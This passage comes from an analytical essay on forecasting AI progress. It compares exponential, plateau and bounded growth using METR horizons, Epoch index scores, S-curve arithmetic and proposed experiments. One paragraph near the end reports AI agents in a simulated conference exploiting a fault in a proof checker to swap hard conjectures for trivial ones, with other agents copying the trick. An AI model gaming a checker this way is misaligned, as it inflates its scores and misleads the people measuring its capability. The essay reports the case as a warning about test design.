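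A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. On that benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on these conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

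None of the eight curves has a ceiling. Some allow a lower slope after a break, so the comparison could have detected a clear slowdown, but it can't show whether growth is approaching a distant limit. An analyst in mid-2024 couldn't have drawn the second line from past data, because no reasoning models existed yet. The next slowdown may be just as hard to predict from past data as this acceleration was.

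The index has kept rising since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is a gain of 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year, compared with Epoch AI's earlier trend of 14 a year. A rate based on two record scores is crude, but it gives no sign that the index is levelling off.

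The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the figures behind METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz explains that public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but he thinks this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

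Forecasts depend on whether a gain is a one-off jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If the old trend is 14 points a year, a one-off jump of 14 points and a doubled rate give the same score after one year. After three years, the score is 14 points above the old trend with the jump and 42 points above it with the doubled rate.

### How stacked S-curves imitate an exponential

The two lines that Epoch AI found could be parts of two S-curves, with reasoning taking over as older methods slowed down. Alexander describes a similar pattern in the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limit and the next replaced it. The last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor.

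In an invented example, five technologies each follow a logistic curve. Their ceilings are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, their midpoints are two years apart, and each at first grows tenfold a year. Total ability is the sum:

A(t) = Σ 10^i/(1 + 10^(2i − t)), for i = 0 to 4

The table compares this sum with an exponential that rises tenfold every two years, which is close to a seven-month doubling time.

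| Year | Exponential | Sum of five S-curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 72 | 72 |
| 6 | 718 | 709 |
| 7 | 2,270 | 1,929 |
| 8 | 7,180 | 6,101 |
| 9 | 22,700 | 10,201 |
| 10 | 71,800 | 11,012 |

For eight years the sum stays within about 15 per cent of the exponential. A year later it is less than half as high as the exponential, and its growth has almost stopped. A sixth technology, with a ceiling of 100,000 and its midpoint in year 10, would keep the sum close to the exponential for longer. But in year 7 it would add only 5 per cent to the total, so an observer at that point could hardly tell whether it was emerging.

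Growth stays exponential in this example only because each new technology arrives on time and has a ceiling ten times higher than the last. The shape of the curve doesn't guarantee that this will continue. When it stops, the curve levels off, but the level it reaches is not an upper bound.

Ge and colleagues prove a related theorem for abilities that are multiplied together. Each of the k abilities follows a sigmoid of the same steepness, and the inflection points are evenly spaced. At first all k grow together, so their product grows as e^(kt). After each inflection point, one more factor stops contributing to the growth. With four factors, the growth rate falls from 4 to roughly 3, 2, 1 and finally zero.

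The theorem therefore describes growth that slows in stages, whereas METR's horizon grew at a fairly steady rate and then sped up. That pattern requires a new factor to appear along the way, as reasoning does in Ge and colleagues' fitted model. They conclude that the forecast depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, a question they leave to others.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to its earlier, slower pace in 2026 or 2027 as growth in reinforcement learning slows. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of training costs, so companies could increase spending on it much faster than their total spending. Once it makes up a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. A forecast like this is easier to test than a fitted sigmoid because it specifies which input will run short.

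### When equal ratios mean unequal gains

A curve of horizons could bend for reasons unrelated to ability, even if it were measured perfectly. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human timings come from a small, biased sample. If people took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would not change. Timing errors change the shape of the curve only if the proportional error differs between short and long tasks.

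Nguyen and Fithian found a difference of this kind in how task length relates to difficulty. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI models to estimate the difficulty of each task separately, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, meaning that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one.

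Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, and a tenfold longer task is normally one unit harder but only 0.2 units harder in the flat region. The horizon would then grow tenfold in 2.4 months inside that region and in a year outside it. A forecaster might see an acceleration followed by an inflection point, even though ability had risen at a constant rate.

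This is relevant to part of the trend, since GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and o1 had one of 40. The new curve also predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's method on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's scores. But they don't dispute the overall exponential growth. Their estimates of ability, rescaled and plotted directly, almost exactly matched METR's chart. They warn that tasks longer than those in the set could add new flat or steep stretches to the curve. A steep stretch would slow the growth of the horizon and could easily be mistaken for a ceiling.

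### Different tasks, different curves

The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that in March 2026 the 50 per cent horizon was between a month and several years for software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is perhaps 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. An AI can write its own tests for these projects and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass. Redwood Research thinks this horizon is already growing faster than exponentially, because each further doubling is easier for a system that recovers from most of its errors.

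The estimated time horizon is much shorter for companies' own work. OpenAI reported success rates for research tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. If we fit METR's formula to these rates, treating every task as the middle length for its group, the 50 per cent horizon is about 50 minutes in March 2026 and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The estimate is rough because there are only two groups for each date and the March horizon is shorter than the tasks in either group. It suggests that horizons on real research are several times shorter than on METR's tasks but are still growing quickly.

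Tests at Epoch AI point to the same gap in level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between AI's performance on real work and the forecasts is also widening. He reports that at 80 per cent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. AI's ability to do work reliably may well be improving more slowly than the 50 per cent figures suggest. But four months of data from one company can't show whether its horizon is approaching a ceiling or growing exponentially with a longer doubling time.

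## Tests and theory that could tell the regimes apart

A longer record of scores would help, but it can't distinguish a plateau from a bound, because a logistic curve describes both. To do that, researchers have to change something, such as the computing power or the training method, and predict the result beforehand. The table gives the predictions for five kinds of study. In each, researchers must also choose the measure of capability beforehand, because changing its scale can change the shape of the curve.

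| Study | Exponential regime | Plateau regime | Bounded regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves registered in advance and scored on later models | The exponential keeps forecasting best | A logistic curve forecasts best until a new method or input arrives, then fails | One logistic curve with one ceiling keeps forecasting best |
| Predicted ceiling tested with ten times the computing power | Results pass the ceiling, or a better method soon replaces this one | Results stop at the ceiling | Results stop at the ceiling |
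| The same test with any method allowed | Each new method raises the ceiling by a similar ratio | Progress stops until a new method passes the old ceiling | New methods may be faster, but all stop near the same level |
| Tasks of growing size with known best answers | The largest size solved keeps growing in proportion | Growth stalls, then a new method restarts it | Every method stalls at about the same size |
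| Research output with computing power held fixed | Yearly percentage gains stay level or rise | Gains shrink, then recover with a new method | Gains shrink towards zero and never recover |

### Forecasts registered in advance

In the first study, forecasters publish their curves, with margins of error, before the models being forecast exist. They also agree on which models will count and how to score the forecasts. Ge and colleagues similarly want researchers to check which curves forecast progress more accurately as new data arrive.

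Epoch AI has built most of what this test needs, including a six-month scoring horizon that it chose before comparing the curves. But it ran the comparison on existing results, and the test would also need a logistic curve with a stated ceiling added to Epoch's eight candidates.

Growth can be slower than exponential without ever stopping. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) studies how well growing amounts of data determine a curve's parameters, using three models of epidemics: exponential growth, growth that follows dA/dt = kA^r with r between 0 and 1, and a model that adds a ceiling. If forecasters left out the second model, a logistic curve could fit best merely because growth was slower than exponential.

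In late 2025 Ho and colleagues forecast about 4.4 capability units by October 2028, by extending a trend of 0.55 units a year. Anthropic's record of 174 on the Epoch index in November 2026 converts to roughly 3.5 to 3.7 units, compared with a forecast of about 3.3 for that date. Progress is therefore a few months ahead of the forecast, though the conversion is crude.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asks AI models to predict AI test scores after April 2026. The models predict that scores on two of the tests, GPQA Diamond and MMMLU, will soon be close to the maximum. Forecasts like these are easy to score but can't identify the regime, because scores on an easy test would approach the maximum under every regime.

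### How many doublings a test needs

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, and an exponential and a logistic curve start together with the same k. After the exponential has doubled n times, the logistic curve is behind it by

gap = log₂(1 + (2^n − 1)/1,000)

where the gap is also measured in doublings. It is 0.04 after five doublings, 0.33 after eight, 1.02 after ten (about the inflection point) and 2.35 after twelve.

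Researchers measure capability at the start and after each doubling, with independent random errors whose standard deviation is σ doublings. They don't know the true starting level or growth rate, so they have to fit the exponential to the same data. The exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and tilting that line slightly removes much of the gap. After ten doublings, the square root of the sum of the squared gaps is 1.24, but fitting the best line reduces it to 0.60.

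That remainder must be at least 2.49σ for a test to detect a real logistic curve 80 per cent of the time while mistaking an exponential for one 5 per cent of the time.

| Typical error of one measurement | Doublings needed | Capability by then, as share of ceiling | Time at seven months a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (σ = 0.1) | 9 | 34% | 5.3 years |
| 19% (σ = 0.25) | 11 | 67% | 6.4 years |
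| 41% (σ = 0.5) | 12 | 80% | 7.0 years |
| A factor of 2 (σ = 1) | 14 | 94% | 8.2 years |

METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.7, between the last two rows. With measurements that noisy, the test works only when growth has nearly finished. Four measurements per doubling would help about as much as halving σ if their errors were independent, but models tested on the same tasks share errors.

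If researchers knew the exponential's start and growth rate exactly, the third row would fall from 12 doublings to about 10. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found a similar benefit from knowing the growth rate when they simulated five noisy measurements of a logistic curve before its inflection point. Over 500 repeats with a true ceiling of 1, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These results make the method look slightly better than it is, because they assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value.

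The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues describe growth in general as k × A × H, where H is a braking factor that falls from 1 to 0 as A nears the ceiling. On a logistic curve, H starts to fall immediately. If H instead stayed at 1 until A reached half the ceiling, growth would be exactly exponential up to that point, and even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before then would give no information about the ceiling.

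They also warn that early fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, and they suggest usually treating such a ceiling as a minimum. Ge and colleagues found an inflection point about five months before their last model, which fits this pattern.

Biologists who study growing cells have the same problem. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide range for the ceiling when simulated data cover only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve. Measuring more often at the start does not help either. In simulations of tumour growth, *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) found that 22 observations in the first five days were not enough to determine the ceiling.

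A sudden change is easier to see. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling in the pace of progress showed up within two or three months. But their method also reported a change 38 per cent of the time, on average, when the pace had stayed the same. Anyone who checks the curves after every new release will also get false alarms, so a registered contest should fix its scoring dates as well.

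### A predicted ceiling and ten times the computing power

Training experiments can cover several doublings of computing power in weeks. Researchers would fit a curve to the early part of a run, publish the ceiling it implies, and then continue the run to ten times the computing power.

Khatri and colleagues have run smaller versions of this test with reinforcement learning. They usually fitted a curve to the first half of a training run and used it to predict the second half. For their larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it 2.8 times as far, to 45,000. The results stayed close to the curve.

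A test over a tenfold increase in compute looks feasible, since it could run from 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours, half the length of their longest run. By their formula, the standard recipe has made 79 per cent of its gain after 5,000 GPU-hours and should have made 99.7 per cent after 50,000. Predicting from an earlier point would be harder and make the test more informative, but the fits become unstable when they include roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run that stopped at 2,500 would leave little data to fit.

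A forecaster could report either a ceiling or steady progress from the same training run, depending on the test questions. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped rising early, while scores on held-back problems of the kind used in training kept improving. The registered prediction should therefore name both kinds of test, and the predicted ceiling should be well below 100 per cent, since no score can rise above that.

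A successful prediction would show that researchers can forecast the ceiling of one method. It would not be evidence against the exponential regime, because successive S-curves can add up to exponential growth even though each method levels off.

### The same test with any method allowed

To separate a plateau from a bound, researchers must be free to change the method. A simple model of cells in a dish shows why. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) uses

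dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K) − δC

where C is the density of cells, r their rate of division and δ their death rate. Suppose one dish has r = 2, δ = 1 and K = 200, and another has r = 1, δ = 0 and K = 100. Both populations follow exactly the same curve and level off at 100. Now halve the death rate. The first population rises to 150, while nothing happens in the second, where no cells were dying. No amount of watching would have distinguished the two dishes.

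An equivalent test for AI would keep the tasks fixed and let teams change the model, its data, its training or the way several systems work together. Researchers would then compare the ceilings of successive methods. If those ceilings were 100, 180 and 324 on the agreed scale, each would be 1.8 times the last, with no sign of a limit. If they were 100, 140, 156 and 162, each gain would be about 0.4 times the one before, suggesting a limit near 167.

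Three or four methods are few, however, and teams may have failed to find a better one. Researchers had failed for decades to disprove the hardness assumptions that fell in October 2026. The methods may also share a weakness. Genewein and colleagues ask whether training on human data confines AI to human concepts. If so, every method that starts from human text could plateau at the same level, and that plateau could be mistaken for a bound. The methods in the test should therefore differ in their data as well as their algorithms.

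Khatri and colleagues made a start when they raised their ceiling with a larger model and longer reasoning, but those were variations on one approach. Genewein and colleagues propose studying when more computing power can replace better methods. They also call for "multi-agent scaling laws", which would describe how a group's ability grows with the number of AI systems in it. Groups matter here because they might pass a ceiling that stops each member.

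### Tasks with a known best answer

A machine's failure to improve is easier to interpret if the examiner knows that a better answer exists. Solved games provide such answers, as in Jones's experiments with Hex, where perfect play was known. An examiner can also start with the answer and make a question from it, for instance by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. The examiner need not be as clever as the machine, so this method should still work above human level.

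The tasks should come in increasing sizes, because once a machine solves every problem of one size, that size can't be used to measure further improvement. If all methods stall at the same size, the cause could be the task itself. Factoring large numbers, for example, may be hard for every possible reasoner. Researchers would need the same result on many unrelated tasks before they called it a bound on intelligence.

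The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues have many of the features needed to tell the regimes apart. Each puzzle has one best move at every step, a program checks the answer, and the 1,480 test puzzles come in five levels of difficulty. Their models rarely solved the hardest level, so better models could still score higher. But they built the test to study how training works, and their largest model has only a billion parameters.

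Genewein and colleagues consider a practical test of general ability above human level an unsolved problem. Their suggestions include having AI systems compete in games or write problems for each other to solve. They also point to SuperARC, which generates tasks at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity and so can keep producing harder ones.

They describe one way such tests can fail. AI agents in a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a fault in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Their scores would have suggested exponential progress, or at least no ceiling.

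DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, quoted by Genewein and colleagues, has proposed a different test, which is whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. We know a human mind can reach this answer. Success would be evidence of the level AI has reached, but a single result can't show whether its growth is exponential or follows an S-curve.

### Research output with computing power held fixed

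The fifth study concerns the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. A company would give each new generation of AI systems that do research the same hardware and human staff, then measure how much each generation reduces the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed score.

Ho and colleagues have estimated something similar from past models. They find that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, algorithms alone would add roughly 0.3 units of capability a year if training runs stopped growing, a little over half the actual trend. But the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold, and the researchers who found these algorithms had more and more computing power for their experiments. Only a real freeze could show what they would have found without that increase.

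A freeze on computing power could also mislead. Some algorithms help only in large models, so a fixed budget might hide good ideas. Even if gains at fixed computing power stopped, capability could still rise with more hardware.

Researchers also need to record how long each round of improvement takes, since shorter rounds can speed up growth even when no round becomes more productive. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report these generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reporting them seems easy, since the companies must know when their training runs start and finish.

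Genewein and colleagues also propose tracking the productivity of AI research systems and measuring how far a fixed AI model can get with more thinking time alone. They want forecasters to combine such measurements in several rival forecasting models, identify the values at which the models' predictions diverge, and keep updating how plausible each model is.

### What a quantitative theory would have to supply

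Each of these studies covers a limited range of capability, so it could miss a factor that slows progress beyond that range. To say anything about levels that no machine has reached, we need a theory that supplies four things.

A theory of how intelligence scales needs a measure with justified spacing, so that "twice as far" has a meaning outside the test. It also needs a function that gives the level of performance for a given amount of resources and task complexity. Finally, it needs a way to place humans on the measure, with their time, tools and number of colleagues stated. This would be especially useful for the strict definition of superintelligence, since nobody can hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years to run one test. Genewein and colleagues call benchmarks based on that definition impractical.

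Finally, the theory must make predictions that could fail. A demanding test would be to predict the ceiling of a new training method before anyone has trained a model with it.

### How the current candidates do

The two formulas of Ho and colleagues combine into a function of the required kind:

score = σ(α(k log F + b − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns capability into a score, F is computing power and D is the difficulty of the test. If α is 1 and a model scores 50 per cent, the formula predicts that ten times the computing power will raise the score to 60 per cent. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, and people could take the same tests. But the spacing depends on the choice of σ, and D comes from AI scores instead of from the task itself, so the formula can't be used to predict how hard a new kind of task will be. The quality of the algorithms, b, also has to be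 measured afterwards. A new method would show up as a change in b, so the formula can't be used to distinguish a plateau from a bound.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a deeper theory is on its way. They call it "learning mechanics" and want it to start from first principles, as physics does, and to predict measurements of training and performance. As evidence, they cite simplified networks that can be solved exactly, the simpler behaviour of networks as width or depth goes to infinity, and laws that hold across many systems. Researchers can record every number inside a network, so predictions are unusually easy to test.

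This programme's main strength is that it makes predictions that could fail. But predicting scaling laws is still one of its open problems, and Simon and colleagues say that real data have defied simple description. Without such a description, the theory has no measure of task complexity. It also isn't meant to place humans on a scale. If it succeeds, it might predict the height of a plateau for neural networks, but it can't set a bound for every possible method because it covers only neural networks.

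Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, covers every method. Its score has a maximum, but the spacing between scores depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, and the theory has no formula for how performance rises with computing power. Recent extensions mostly address other gaps. AIXI considers only environments that a computer can at least approximate from below, which excludes a world containing another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) widens the range of environments so that such agents can reason about one another. That could matter for groups of machines, but it doesn't give a curve of performance against computing power.

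*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) comes closer to a usable measure. It defines the "work-bounded complexity" of a task as the length of the shortest extra input, roughly a hint, that a system needs to reach a stated performance within a stated amount of computing work. The length is in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If one system needs a 200-bit hint to find a proof within its budget and another needs none, the task's complexity is 200 bits for the first system and zero for the second. Unlike the Legg–Hutter score, the definition includes resources, task and performance together.

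The number is hard to find. One could try every hint in order of length, but there are 2^200 hints of 200 bits. Nobody could find the shortest hint for a person that way either. The definition alone also doesn't determine how quickly the shortest hint shrinks as the work budget grows, which is the curve in dispute.

A general formula for that curve may not exist. Genewein and colleagues point to a result about compression, which is mathematically equivalent to prediction. A program too short to reproduce some data exactly can still approximate them, but no general method can determine in advance how good the best approximation of each length will be, so one has to run the programs to find out. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect forecasting to rely on experiments first, with theory in support, and ask for theory that identifies the classes of problem where good approximations are possible.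 Researchers might still be able to derive how performance grows with computing power for such a class.
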